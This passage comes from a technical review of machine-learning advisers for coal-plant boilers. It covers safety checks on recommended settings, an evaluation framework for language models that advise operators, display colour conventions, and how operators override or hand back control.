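Some limits apply to the settings themselves, such as the travel of a damper, and software can check these exactly. Others apply to results, such as carbon monoxide or steam temperature, and need a prediction. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits of the first kind and 24 of the second. For limits on results, they added a margin for uncertainty:

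μ + ασ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the average prediction of several models, σ is the spread between them, *u* is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the models predict 85 parts per million of carbon monoxide on average, with a spread of 10, and the limit is 100. The recommendation passes with α = 1 (95) and fails with α = 2 (105).

If a plant makes this prediction with the simulator used to train the policy, any simulator error that distorted the policy will also distort the check. A separate model, such as a regression fitted to deliberate tests on the boiler, gives better protection.

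Permitted values can also depend on what the equipment is doing. Lademann and colleagues describe a rule that stopped their learned controller from switching off an engine that had run for less than three hours. Luo and colleagues' cooling system software ignored actions that did not apply in the current operating mode. A boiler adviser could likewise withhold advice on the dampers of a burner row that is out of service.

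Power Magazine's *Unlocking Power Plant Efficiency*, an article by a consultant who builds such models, describes limits that engineers add after training, including a maximum steam temperature and a minimum oxygen level. The software uses these limits to "filter or adjust" the recommendations. Filtering and adjusting have different risks, although the article treats them as interchangeable.

Adjusting a recommendation usually means finding the permitted set of values closest to the original:

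choose *x* to minimize ‖*x* − *a*‖², subject to *x* being permitted,

where *a* is the policy's recommendation. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) introduced a "safety layer" that solves a problem of this kind after every output of the policy. When each limit concerns only one setting, the calculation amounts to clipping each value separately.

Clipping each setting to its limit may produce a combination that the policy never evaluated. Suppose the policy recommends 4% more coal for the upper burners and opening their air damper from 50% to 72%, but the damper's limit is 60%. Clipping keeps all the extra coal but allows less than half of the extra damper opening. Both values are within their limits, yet the upper burners may be short of air and produce more carbon monoxide than before. Which permitted combination is closest to the recommendation also depends on the units.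 One percentage point is a tiny change for a damper and a very large one for flue-gas oxygen, so engineers have to scale the settings before comparing distances.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a proposal for data centres, partly addresses this problem by running corrected policies in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the facility, before deployment. An adviser can likewise repeat its checks on each clipped set of recommended values, as it would for a new proposal.

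Luo and colleagues avoided clipping. Every five minutes, their system generated about 100,000 candidate actions that met the limits on settings, discarded those whose predicted results broke a limit, and chose from the rest. The model had therefore evaluated every chosen action as a whole. Regression with an optimizer can work the same way, but a policy like DeepThermal's returns only one action, so there is no alternative if that action breaks a limit.

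Withholding is the better default for such a policy, because at steady load the plant forgoes only a small saving for a few minutes. Clipping is reasonable when the excess is small and the clipped set passes every check again. If the policy keeps recommending a value beyond the same limit, engineers should investigate, because either the limit or the policy is wrong.

Sometimes no set of values passes. Luo and colleagues found that their limits occasionally contradicted each other and left no possible action, so they had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary. When limits conflict, an adviser should withhold its advice and show the engineers which ones.

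### Large moves in small steps

A recommended value can be within limits and still be too far from the present one. Suppose the flue gas contains 3.2% oxygen and the policy recommends 2.7%. The plant allows a change of at most 0.1 points every ten minutes, so the move takes five steps over 50 minutes. To catch incomplete combustion, the software checks carbon monoxide ten minutes after each step. The limit is 100 parts per million, and the software stops at 80 to leave a margin. With invented readings, starting from 30, the move might go like this:

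| Minute of the step | New oxygen setpoint | Carbon monoxide ten minutes later | Next advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 32 | Continue |
| 10 | 3.0% | 36 | Continue |
| 20 | 2.9% | 43 | Continue |
| 30 | 2.8% | 55 | Continue |
| 40 | 2.7% | 74 | Stay here |

Carbon monoxide rises faster as oxygen falls. It had gone up by 4 after the second step, and a straight-line projection from there would have given 48 at the end instead of 74. The software therefore needs a fresh measurement after every step. If the reading at minute 40 had been 85, the software would have withheld the last step and recommended going back to 2.9% oxygen.

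The remaining steps are valid only while conditions stay the same. If the load changes at minute 25, the software should cancel them and start again from a new recommendation.

Making this move in stages takes five entries instead of one, so a plant has to reserve staging for the few settings where a sudden change could do harm.

### Moves that are safe only together

An operator carries out recommended changes one at a time, so the boiler passes through combinations of settings that the policy did not recommend. Some of these may be unsafe even when the final combination is safe.

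A recommendation can be safe once it is complete but unsafe while an operator is carrying it out. For example, a forced-draft fan blows air into a furnace and an induced-draft fan draws gas out. Suppose an operator sets both by hand, and the furnace pressure is 100 pascals below the pressure outside (−100) and has to stay between −200 and −50. The policy recommends more flow from both fans. The forced-draft move would raise the pressure by 120 pascals and the induced-draft move would lower it by 120, so together they would leave it unchanged. But making either move in full before starting the other would take the pressure out of range. The forced-draft move would raise it to +20, and hot gas would leak out. The induced-draft move would lower it to −220.

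Splitting each move in half solves the problem if the operator starts with the induced-draft fan. The pressure then drops from −100 to −160 and returns to −100, twice. Starting with the forced-draft fan would raise it to −40, which is too high. The safe sequence also leaves the furnace within its limits if the operator has to respond to an alarm after any of the four moves.

The adviser should therefore present these moves as one item, in a fixed order, for the operator to accept or reject as a whole. If it listed the two fans separately, an operator might accept one and reject the other.

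Software can't test every combination of 30 recommended moves in advance, because there are about 1.07 billion. Testing one chosen order takes 30 predictions, one for the state after each move. Engineers can also list the pairs of moves they already know belong together, such as coal and air for the same burners. If an operator departs from the order, the software has to withdraw the remaining moves and recalculate.

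### Alarms and procedures in force

A recommendation can pass every numerical check and still be wrong for the plant's current situation. Operators may be following a procedure that fixes certain settings, or responding to an alarm may take priority over saving fuel. The software therefore needs a list of active alarms and procedures and the equipment each one affects. Operators have to enter some of this themselves, because a distributed control system (DCS) does not necessarily record which written procedure they are following.

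Advice can return when the alarm clears, but a reading that hovers around the limit would make the advice appear and disappear repeatedly. The alarms in OperAItor avoid this with two thresholds. A high alarm starts at one value and clears only when the reading falls below a second, lower value. An adviser can use the same rule.

*ADMITBench* is a framework for deciding whether a proposed action is acceptable under a plant's rules. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, designed it for large language models that advise operators during faults. They judge the action separately from the diagnosis because a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling and then recommend something that skips a mandatory step, or misread the fault but sensibly tell the operator to hold and verify a measurement. *ADMITBench* counts verifying, holding and escalating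 to someone with more authority as valid actions.

The model submits a structured record with its proposed action, diagnosis, evidence, completed checks and a way to reverse the action. The record then has to pass five gates:

- **T0:** the record is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant's files.
- **T1:** the evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
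- **T2:** the record addresses the hazard that matters for this decision, or passes the decision upward.
- **T3:** the adviser has the authority to propose the action, and the action follows procedure.
- **T4:** the predicted physical consequences are acceptable over a fixed period.

Only records that pass all five gates receive a score, a weighted average in which T3 (authority and procedure) counts for 20%. The gates come first because an average can hide a serious fault. A proposal with zero for T3 and perfect marks elsewhere would still score 0.80.

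The framework also defines three levels of authority. A model at the lowest level may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. A model at the middle level may propose limited corrective actions for human approval, and one at the highest level may act within set bounds. An adviser like DeepThermal belongs at the middle level because it recommends specific settings.

The first release covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues have published no results for any model, and they plan a test on a larger simulated plant to find out whether the method transfers. They state that a pass means only that one record met the rules in one plant file: "It does not establish that the model, profile, or plant is safe." A pass also does not certify functional safety, replace a hazard study, authorize deployment or show that operators would use the advice well. A missing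 procedure or a wrong limit in the plant file would make the verdict wrong.

A policy that returns only numbers can't fill in such a record by itself. The surrounding software could supply the evidence and check authority and procedure, but T2 has no natural equivalent because the policy doesn't describe a hazard.

### Results from a simulated plant

OperAItor provides the first published results for these gates, but it isn't an independent test because Vyas and Mercangöz co-wrote both it and *ADMITBench*. Language models had to keep a simulated reactor and distillation column running through 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant stop if nobody intervened. Simple software first rejected malformed or out-of-range commands. The study then compared five setups: no further check, review by a second call to the same language model, a 30-minute simulation, gates T0 to T3, and all five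 gates. The table gives the number of plant stops.

| Model | No further check | Language-model review | Simulation | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The checks most helped the small Llama model and GPT-5 nano when it could intervene every five minutes. They made little difference for the other models. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops is weak evidence. Part of Llama's improvement came from having to fill in the record rather than from having bad actions blocked. In four scenarios where a pump failed, it did nothing without the checks but started the spare pump with them. A numerical policy would not benefit from filling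 in a record.

One scenario shows why range limits are not enough. A drum was leaking, and GPT-5 nano, with no check beyond the range limits, lowered the target for the drum's liquid level. The new target was within the permitted range, but reaching it meant drawing more liquid out. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the model had done nothing. With the simulation check, the system instead reduced production and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

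Gate T4 similarly compares the recommended action with doing nothing. It measures the margin to each protection limit on a scale from 1 at normal operation to 0 at the limit. It rejects an action that would cross a limit or make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action. For example, the column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar with no action, the margin is (1.35 − 1.14)/0.35 = 0.6. An action that lets the pressure peak at 1.245 bar leaves a margin of 0.3, so the gate rejects it even though the column would not trip. The comparison also matters when deciding whether to withhold a recommendation, because keeping the present settings is not always safe when a fault is developing.

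The simulation checks used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state, and the plant's clock stopped while they ran. Neither would be possible in a real power plant. When GPT-5 nano made one decision per event, each decision took an average of 118 seconds with the simulation check and 28 seconds with gates T0 to T3. In a real control room, the readings would age during that time, so the software would have to check again that they were recent enough before showing the result.

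Vyas and Mercangöz also tested the gates with 20 proposals designed to be unacceptable. The gates blocked 12 and let eight through. Of the 12 blocked, four would have bypassed a protective function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped steps in a procedure. Vyas and Mercangöz write that none of the checks certifies industrial safety, and that the rule-based gates show only that an action complies with the written rules, which may be wrong.

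## Showing current and recommended values

Once a recommendation has passed its checks, the operator has to find it on a screen, compare it with the current setting and judge whether the change is worth making. DeepThermal has an overview screen and one screen for each stage, such as the coal mills, the burners, the air supply and the steam circuit. The overview shows live values of the main measurements and has a panel where staff enter the coal's chemistry. The burner screen shows recommended positions for the secondary-air valves.

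Zhan and colleagues show each control variable on two lines, with the current value on top and the recommended value below it in red, yellow or blue. Red marks a large deviation and yellow a medium one, and the operator should adjust the variable in either case. Blue evidently marks all other values.

The developers rearranged the screens for each plant to match its DCS but kept the underlying software the same. An operator who knows where a damper appears on the DCS can find it in the same place on the adviser, which helps when copying a number from one screen to the other. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to assess nuclear control rooms, likewise recommends display formats that fit accepted usage and users' habits.

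Zhan and colleagues do not give the deviations at which the colours change, and they report no usability test. Their plant trials measured the boiler, so the results can't show how quickly operators read the screens, or how often they overlooked a value or entered a wrong one. A plant that copies the design has to set its own thresholds and test the display.

### Setting the colour thresholds

Control variables come in different units, so a single threshold on the raw deviation doesn't work for all of them. Suppose a damper is 42% open and the policy recommends 55%, while flue-gas oxygen is at 3.2% and the policy recommends 2.7%. The raw deviations are 13 and 0.5. With a threshold of 5, the display would colour the damper but could never colour the oxygen setpoint, because its permitted band runs from 2.5% to 4.0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would get the oxygen setpoint coloured, along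 with almost every damper on the screen.

Dividing each deviation by the width of the variable's range puts them on a common scale:

*d* = |recommended − current| / (highest permitted − lowest permitted).

If the damper can use its full travel, its deviation is 13/100, or 13%. The oxygen band is 1.5 points wide, so the oxygen setpoint's deviation is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If yellow starts at 10% and red at 25%, the damper is shown in yellow and the oxygen setpoint in red.

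The result depends on the range engineers choose. If the plant allows the damper to move only between 30% and 60%, the same 13 points are 43% of its range, and the damper also turns red. Engineers should therefore define the range the same way for every variable, preferably as the band in which operators may set it.

The display could instead divide the difference between the current and recommended values by how much operators normally vary the setting at that load. This would highlight advice that departs from past practice. It works badly where operators rarely change settings, as at Baldwin before the optimizers, because the normal variation is close to zero and almost every recommendation turns red.

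When a move is made in stages, the colour should depend on the distance to the final value. If it depended on each step alone, a first step from 3.2% to 3.1% oxygen would stay blue because it covers only 7% of the band, although the full move covers 33%.

A single threshold also makes colours flicker, because the policy recalculates its advice from noisy readings and a deviation near 25% can cross the threshold at every update. Paired thresholds, like those of OperAItor's alarms, prevent this. In this invented example, red switches on at 25%, and in the last column it stays on until the deviation falls below 20%.

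| Seconds | Deviation | Colour with one threshold | Colour with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | Yellow | Yellow |
| 30 | 26% | Red | Red |
| 60 | 24% | Yellow | Red |
| 90 | 26% | Red | Red |
| 120 | 22% | Yellow | Red |
| 150 | 19% | Yellow | Yellow |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of colour changes from four to two. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the normal noise. If the recommended oxygen value varies by 0.03 points either way, the deviation moves across 4% of the band, so a gap of 5% is just enough. Yellow needs its own pair of thresholds, such as 10% and 5%.

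### Distance, benefit or urgency

DeepThermal's colours show how far a setting is from the recommended value, but they are a poor guide to how much the change matters. The plant may have run safely for hours with the damper at 42%. A large deviation means the policy would set the boiler differently, and ignoring the recommendation usually burns some extra fuel.

That cost is small per hour. For their economic estimates, James and colleagues assumed a heat rate of 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour and coal at $1.50 per million Btu. At those values, a 600-megawatt unit burns about $9,000 of coal an hour, so a saving of 0.5% is worth $45 an hour. That adds up to a lot of money over a year, but an operator can safely forgo it for twenty minutes while dealing with something else.

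The display could rank advice by expected benefit or by urgency instead. The order can differ completely, as in these invented cases:

| Recommendation | Deviation | Expected gain in efficiency | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an air damper from 80% to 40% | 40% of its range | 0.01 points | None |
| Lower oxygen from 3.2% to 2.7% | 33% of its band | 0.15 points | None |
| Cool the coal stream leaving a mill by 2°C | 8% of its band | None | About 15 minutes before the temperature alarm |

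The damper comes first by distance, the oxygen setpoint by benefit and the mill by urgency.

Distance is the easiest to calculate and needs no further model. Benefit is closer to what the operator wants to know, but it is hard to assign to a single setting because the settings interact. Suppose that efficiency is now 93.40%, and a model predicts 93.60% if the operator both sends more coal to the upper burners and opens their air damper. It predicts 93.30% with only the extra coal and 93.38% with only the extra air. Leaving the coal change out of the pair would lose 0.22 points and leaving out the damper change would lose 0.30, which adds up to 0.52, although the two changes together gain only 0.20. The display should therefore give one figure for the pair.

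Benefit estimates from the model used to train the policy can also make the worst advice stand out most, because the display will give the strongest colour to settings whose benefit the model overestimates. Estimates from the separate model that checks recommendations are safer.

Baldwin's combustion optimizer ranked its advice by projected savings. For each item, it compared the unit's predicted cost over the previous seven days with and without the advice. It multiplied the difference by four and showed the result as the savings for the next 28 days. This assumes that the next four weeks will resemble the last one, which is reasonable for a lasting problem. It would be misleading for a damper position that the policy will revise within minutes, where dollars per hour is a better unit.

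Baldwin's screens showed each issue's priority in a separate column. Each issue started with a default priority, which users could change according to importance and urgency. For example, the soot-cleaning optimizer gave low cleaning activity a higher priority in two horizontal sections of the boiler than in other zones, because soot in those sections could eventually plug the gas path.

Expected benefit is the best basis for colouring and ordering fuel-saving recommendations if the plant has a trusted model to estimate it. Otherwise, the difference between the current and recommended values is an acceptable substitute. Urgent matters belong in the alarm system, where operators already look for them.

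### Red and yellow in a control room

In many control rooms, red and yellow already have other meanings. Bill Hollifield is a member of the committee responsible for ISA-101, the International Society of Automation's standard for control-system displays. In *How to Maximize Operator Effectiveness with a High-Performance HMI* (a human-machine interface, the set of screens from which people run a plant), he makes the usual argument that alarm colours should serve no other purpose, because every other use makes them less noticeable. Bright colours should mark abnormal situations, against a grey background.

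A style guide for coal-plant screens in EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) assigns red to alarms of the highest priority, yellow to the second, orange to the third and magenta to the fourth. On a DCS that followed this guide, DeepThermal's red and yellow numbers would look like the two most serious kinds of alarm. Its blue could also lead an operator to mistake a recommended value for a measured one, because the guide uses dark blue for live measurements. The guide and Hollifield's article are not independent sources, because Hollifield was one of the EPRI study's investigators and works for PAS, the consultancy that carried it out.

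Hollifield notes that the power industry also uses red for energized equipment, while other industries use it for equipment that is off. A red number beside a damper could therefore suggest an alarm, an open damper or a large deviation.

*Evaluation of Control Room Interface Designs to Support Modernization* (Le Blanc, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2017) identifies the same conflict in nuclear guidance. Designers are supposed to keep the conventions operators know, including red and green for valve positions, but red also stands for danger and alarms. The paper cites the colour advice in the 2002 edition of the NRC guidelines (NUREG-0700) as an example of guidance that is open to interpretation.

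The automation section of the current edition, Revision 3, covers aids for analysing a situation and making decisions, so it is relevant to an adviser in a nuclear plant. The guidelines are not legal requirements, and NRC reviewers may accept a design that departs from them. A coal plant can use the guidelines as a checklist.

Showing the advice on a separate monitor reduces the problem, since red advice there can't hide an alarm on the DCS screen. But the same operator looks at both screens all day, and DeepThermal's matched layout makes them look alike. Distinct colours for the advice become more important as the layouts become more similar.

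### What two studies found

EPRI tested new screens on the training simulator of the Gerald Gentleman Station, a coal plant in Nebraska. The existing screens dated from the early 1990s and used red and yellow heavily on a blue background. The new ones had grey backgrounds, used the alarm colours only for alarms, and added trend graphs and an overview. They also replaced many plain numbers with small vertical scales, each with a pointer showing the value relative to its normal and alarm ranges.

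Eight operators, with an average of almost eight years of operating experience, worked through four scenarios on both sets of screens. Half began with the old screens and half with the new, after a 90-minute introduction to the new ones. The scenarios were swapping a coal mill, reducing load after losing a mill, reducing load with stuck dampers, and cutting load by half after a pump failure. The new screens made no significant difference to how long any of the scenarios took.

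The results for noticing faults were mixed. The table shows how many of the eight operators missed each fault for which EPRI reports a count.

| Fault | Missed on old screens | Missed on new screens |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck secondary-air damper | 5 | 2 |
| Stuck level valve on a feedwater tank | 0 | 2 |
| Stuck turbine control valve | 1 | 2 |
| Stuck air damper on a mill, during the large load cut | 7 | 7 |

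The first fault was a stuck mill damper. Among operators meeting it for the first time, all four with the new screens noticed it and none of the four with the old screens did. A split like this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But across all four faults, operators missed a fault 13 times with each set of screens. They also noticed another stuck mill damper faster with the old screens in the third scenario. In the final scenario, one operator with each set lost all of the unit's output.

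The operators strongly preferred the new screens, and two of them noticed a failing coal feeder before it tripped. EPRI presents the results as favourable overall, but the counts support only the narrower conclusion that good screens can make some faults much easier to see. The counts can't isolate the effect of colour, because the layout, graphs and scales changed at the same time. Many of the operators also knew what to expect in their second run.

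EPRI cites a larger simulator study by Nova Chemicals and the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group. In that study, 21 operators detected 48% of abnormal situations before an alarm when using redesigned screens, compared with 10% when using traditional ones. The two types of screen also differed in more than colour.

The new screens at Gerald Gentleman showed a valve's ordered and actual positions, but the difference between them was hard to see. PAS later put both on one scale, with an alarm for a lasting mismatch above 5% to 10%. An adviser can also hide a mismatch if it takes the ordered position as the current value. A damper that sticks at 42% after an operator enters the recommended 55% will then appear to be at 55%. The display should also show the measured position whenever it differs from the ordered one.

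Another feature looked good only at full load. PAS drew the readings of the eight mills as points around a circle, so that an abnormal reading would stand out. The plant normally runs seven mills, which left a gap in the shape, and an operator compared the shape at part load to a "squashed bug". Designers of an adviser should test their screens with equipment out of service.

Operators' satisfaction is a poor measure of a display's quality. Operators who started with the old screens suggested almost no improvements to them, while those who had just used the new screens suggested many. A usability test should therefore let operators try at least two designs and record their errors as well as their opinions.

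In a study at Idaho National Laboratory, Le Blanc and colleagues tested colour more directly, using static pictures of a planned display for processing liquid radioactive waste at a nuclear plant. Valves and pumps were either the usual red and green or white and grey. Pipes were either all grey or in muted colours that distinguished the liquids inside. Every participant saw all four combinations, in varying order.

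Of the twelve operators who took part, ten completed the response-time tests, and eight of those also produced usable eye-tracking data. The operators answered questions such as whether a valve was open, or how opening it would affect the level in a tank. Some pictures contained an alarm, which operators had to report first.

Operators found the state of a single valve or pump faster when the equipment was red and green, but they made more mistakes. On the harder questions about the effects of an action, they were fastest with white and grey equipment and coloured pipes. They also missed fewer alarms when the equipment was white and grey, probably because the display used the same red for alarms as for equipment status. They missed the fewest with grey equipment and grey pipes, although the difference among the four versions was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.057). Colour did not affect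 how quickly operators reported the alarms they did notice.

The test was small, with ten people looking at still pictures, and none of the pictures contained advice. Still, the finding about alarms applies closely to DeepThermal's colours. If a third of its 30 to 50 recommended values were red, the operator would see 10 to 17 red numbers across several screens during normal running, which would make an alarm in the same red harder to pick out.

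Le Blanc and colleagues recommend muted colours for the background and strong colours for abnormal states, and advise against removing colour altogether. An adviser could follow this by using one muted colour that the plant reserves for advice, with darker shades for larger deviations. The advice would be less noticeable, which is acceptable when a delay costs tens of dollars an hour.

### Colour blindness

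Some operators can't tell certain colours apart. EPRI's style guide lists red and green, green and yellow, and white and cyan as common problem pairs. It recommends redundant coding, which means giving the same information in more than one way. For example, the guide shows an alarm's priority by colour, shape and number. Hollifield also insists that colour should never be the only sign of an important condition.

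An operator who can't see DeepThermal's colours can still subtract the current value from the recommended one, but the colours are meant to spare operators from doing that for 30 to 50 pairs. The display could also show the direction of the change with an arrow, or two arrows for a large deviation, and print the difference, such as "+13".

Printing the screen in greyscale is a simple way to test whether its colours are easy to tell apart by brightness alone. In a standard conversion, where 0 is black and 255 is white, pure red becomes 76, pure blue 29 and pure yellow 226. Red and blue are both dark, so the largest and smallest deviations would look most alike. DeepThermal's exact shades may differ, but any design that relies on these three colours needs this test.

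A scale like those in the EPRI study can convey much of the information about a recommended change without colour. It would show the permitted range of a setting, with a solid pointer for the current value and a hollow one for the recommended value. For oxygen the pointers would be a third of the scale apart, and for the damper about an eighth. The operator could see at once how large the change is and how close it comes to a limit.

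### What else to show

An operator can see from the two numbers what to change, but not why or what should happen next. The home page of Baldwin's combustion optimizer gave more detail in its upper left part, which listed advice about actions the optimizer could not take itself. Each item had a description, the actual and target values, a priority and the projected savings. Users could click buttons to see the history of the problem and related plant data, and they could close an item or silence it for some hours.

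Below the advice, a panel headed "What's Going on Now and Why" explained the optimizer's latest automatic change. It listed each objective's actual, predicted and target values and its weight in the decision, then the value of each setting before and after the change. The right side of the page compared the past 28 days with two calculated alternatives, one with no optimization and one with every known improvement in place.

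This amount of detail was possible because advice was rare. James and colleagues count 492 instances across the three units in 2007, a little over one a day. Of these, 397 came from the product that looked for failing equipment and only 46 from the combustion optimizer. A system that revises dozens of settings every few minutes can't attach a page of explanation to each, but it can give one explanation for each group of related moves and show further detail when the operator clicks on it. The overview can show how many groups are waiting at each stage, since an operator looking at the burner screen won't see new advice for the mills.

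For the oxygen move, the display might contain the following (the figures are invented):

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Current and recommended values | 3.2% now, 2.7% recommended |
| Next entry | 3.1%, then wait ten minutes |
| Reason | Less heat leaves through the stack |
| Expected effect | Efficiency up by 0.1 to 0.2 points; carbon monoxide up from 30 to between 50 and 80 parts per million |
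| Age | Calculated at 14:32, at 248 megawatts |
| Expiry | 14:42, or earlier if the load changes by 5 megawatts |

**Reasons.** An explanation of a recommended value has to come from another model or from rules that engineers write. It may be good engineering without describing how the policy reached its output. On an analysis screen in Baldwin's software, a user could select a change in a measurement and get a ranking of its likely causes. The ranking came from the optimizer's models, so its accuracy depended on theirs. Explanations can change how much operators rely on advice, so a plant should test them like any other part of the display.

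**Expected effect.** The display should show the effect on each objective separately, because the best overall result can make one of them worse. Baldwin's benchmarks showed a negative saving in such cases, for instance when cutting nitrogen oxides would raise a unit's heat rate. A single score would hide that trade-off from an operator who knows that the plant is close to its emissions limit. Separate figures also let the operator compare each prediction with the result. If carbon monoxide reaches 90 when the display predicted at most 80, the operator should hold off on the next step.

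A predicted gain given as a range, such as 0.1 to 0.2 points, is easier to use than a statement that the system is 85% confident, which could refer to the readings, the model or the benefit. The range can come from the spread of several models' predictions. If the range includes a loss, there is little reason to recommend the change.

Operators can't tell old advice from new unless the display shows when it was calculated. The load at that moment matters as much as the time, because a recommendation calculated at 248 megawatts may be wrong two minutes later at 230. Expired numbers should disappear from the display, since an operator in a hurry may not read the time beside them. EPRI's style guide has a mark for values entered by hand, which an adviser could use for the coal chemistry, along with the date of the analysis.

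An empty space where the recommended value should be can mean that the current setting is already the best one, that the software has withheld its advice, or that the adviser has stopped working. The operator should respond differently to each. If the current setting is best, the display can show the current and recommended values as equal. If the software has withheld its advice, the display should give the reason, for example "No advice: oxygen reading has not changed for ten minutes". Similarly, Baldwin's soot-cleaning page reported that a rule had suspended cleaning because the furnace gas was too cool.

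An adviser that has crashed can't send a warning, and its last recommendations may stay on the screen. The display software therefore needs its own timer. If no new signal arrives from the adviser within, say, two minutes, the software should remove the recommended values and show "Adviser not running". Current values can stay if they come directly from the DCS, but if they pass through the adviser's computer, they are out of date and should be removed too.

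## Operator override and return to ordinary control

An operator needs to be able to refuse a recommendation as easily as carry it out. Plants can arrange this in four ways, which differ most in what happens when the operator does not respond.

| Method | To accept, the operator | To refuse, the operator | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual entry | Types the value into the DCS | Leaves the setting alone | The present setting stays |
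| One-action confirmation | Presses a button, and the DCS applies the value | Presses "reject" or ignores it | The present setting stays |
| Group approval | Approves several linked moves, which the DCS makes in order | Rejects the group, or presses "stop" once it has started | Nothing changes before approval; after it, the remaining moves go ahead |
| Closed-loop mode | Switches the system on once | Switches off one setting or the whole system | The system keeps changing settings |

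DeepThermal uses manual entry, which also works at plants with old controls. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that a neural-network optimizer at W. A. Parish Unit 8, a 600-megawatt coal unit, was originally specified as an advisory system because the unit had no modern DCS. The main weakness of manual entry is typing errors. If a damper is at 45% and the operator enters 25% instead of 52%, the damper moves 20 points in the wrong direction. The DCS can catch most such errors by requiring confirmation of any change above a certain size.

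One-action confirmation removes typing errors but makes a timing error possible. If the recommendation changes from 52% to 58% just as the operator presses the button, the DCS could apply a value the operator has not read. It should apply the 52% that the operator read, or reject the confirmation and prompt the operator to look again.

The button for accepting a recommended damper setting also needs a path for sending numbers into the distributed control system (DCS), and CISA advises plants to restrict such paths. It is safer for the adviser to write its number to a separate field that doesn't affect the damper. When the operator presses the button, the DCS checks the number against its limits and copies it to the damper's setpoint. A faulty adviser can then put a wrong number in the field but can't move the damper by itself.

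Group approval suits moves that are safe only when made together, such as those of the two fans. It works less well for long sequences. In the staged oxygen reduction described earlier, a single approval at the start would authorize changes for the next 40 minutes, even if the operator had turned to something else. In effect, the plant would be in closed-loop mode for that time. Operators should therefore separately approve each step that depends on a fresh measurement, and use group approval for moves that finish within a minute or two.

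*GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* describes how GNOCIS could either send its setpoints to the operator or apply them automatically in closed loop. In closed loop, an operator has to notice an unwanted change before refusing it. The operator screen in Emerson's *Ovation Combustion Optimization* lists the "permissives", the conditions that must hold before the operator can switch the system on. It also compares the optimizer's setpoints with those of the DCS.

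Manual entry is best for a new adviser or one that recommends only a few changes. If an adviser recommends changes to dozens of settings, approving them as a group takes much less work and keeps linked changes together.

### Baldwin's enable switches

Operators at Baldwin controlled the closed-loop optimizers from dedicated DCS screens. A master switch let the combustion optimizer adjust fuel and air settings, and operators could also enable or disable each setting separately. James and colleagues count more than 50 adjustable settings on Units 1 and 2 and more than 25 (elsewhere, more than 30) on Unit 3. The soot-cleaning optimizer had only a master switch. The combustion optimizer's home page showed how many settings in each group were enabled, so users could see whether part of the system was off.

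If each setting has its own switch, an operator can exclude a sticking damper and continue optimizing the other settings. An optimizer that searches a regression model can easily hold that damper fixed and find the best values for the rest. A policy like DeepThermal's can't recalculate the other settings with one held fixed, so the software should withhold any recommended changes linked to the damper and recheck the remaining changes together.

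The records cover 1,450 days, or about four years. Over that period, the master enable was on for a growing share of the time on all three units, and the share of individual settings enabled generally rose on Units 1 and 2. James and colleagues graph both trends but do not give an average for either.

The percentage enabled measures permission, which depends on much more than the operators' opinion, so these trends do not by themselves show growing trust. Unit 3 started late because engineers were waiting for an outage. Its soot-cleaning optimizer ran only intermittently, at first while engineers coordinated it with the combustion optimizer and later because the sensors that measured soot on the furnace walls had problems. The plant also limited the risk to its units by asking NeuCo to start with the problems it most wanted to solve, which were control of the 28 cyclones (the barrel-shaped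 burners of Units 1 and 2) and of Unit 3's air dampers. As a result, many settings that strongly affect the boiler were still unused at the end of the project.

An invented example shows how much the calculation matters. Suppose the DCS has 50 adjustable settings, the plant allows operators to enable 30 of them, and they enable all 30. The master switch is on 80% of the time. The share of settings enabled is

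- 100% of those the plant allows, while the master switch is on;
- 30/50 = 60% of those installed, while the master switch is on;
- 0.8 × 60% = 48% of those installed, over all hours.

All three figures describe the same operators, who have used everything available to them.

A high percentage is ambiguous too. Operators may be satisfied with the system, management may have told them to use it, or they may have left the switch where the previous shift put it. Switch-offs are more informative, especially when an operator disables a setting soon after the optimizer has moved it. In advisory mode the corresponding measure is adherence, the share of recommendations that operators carry out. Operators can't raise adherence by doing nothing, because they have to act on each recommendation they accept.

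### Handing back control without a jump

Closed-loop optimizers usually work on top of the ordinary controls. At the Antelope Valley coal plant in North Dakota, the optimizer calculates the difference between the DCS's setpoint and the best one, then adds it to the DCS's setpoint as a bias. The operator can return to the DCS's own setpoint at any time, according to Power Magazine's *Combustion Optimization to Improve Heat Rate and Lower NOx*, an article by engineers from the plant's owner and from Siemens Energy, which makes the optimizer. Turbomachinery Magazine's *AI, ML Talks at POWERGEN 2024 with Siemens Energy, Jeffrey Energy Center* (2024) reports that Siemens likewise describes its optimizers at the Jeffrey Energy Center as an addition to the DCS, not a replacement.

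Suppose the boiler designer's standard curve gives 3.2% oxygen and the optimizer's bias is −0.4, so the setpoint is 2.8%. If switching off the optimizer deletes the bias at once, the setpoint jumps by 0.4 points, and the sudden change in air flow disturbs the furnace pressure and the steam temperature. The switch should instead stop new moves immediately and remove the existing bias gradually, for example over ten minutes at 0.04 points a minute. The operator should also be able to keep the present bias, since they may want the changes to stop but have no objection to the current settings.

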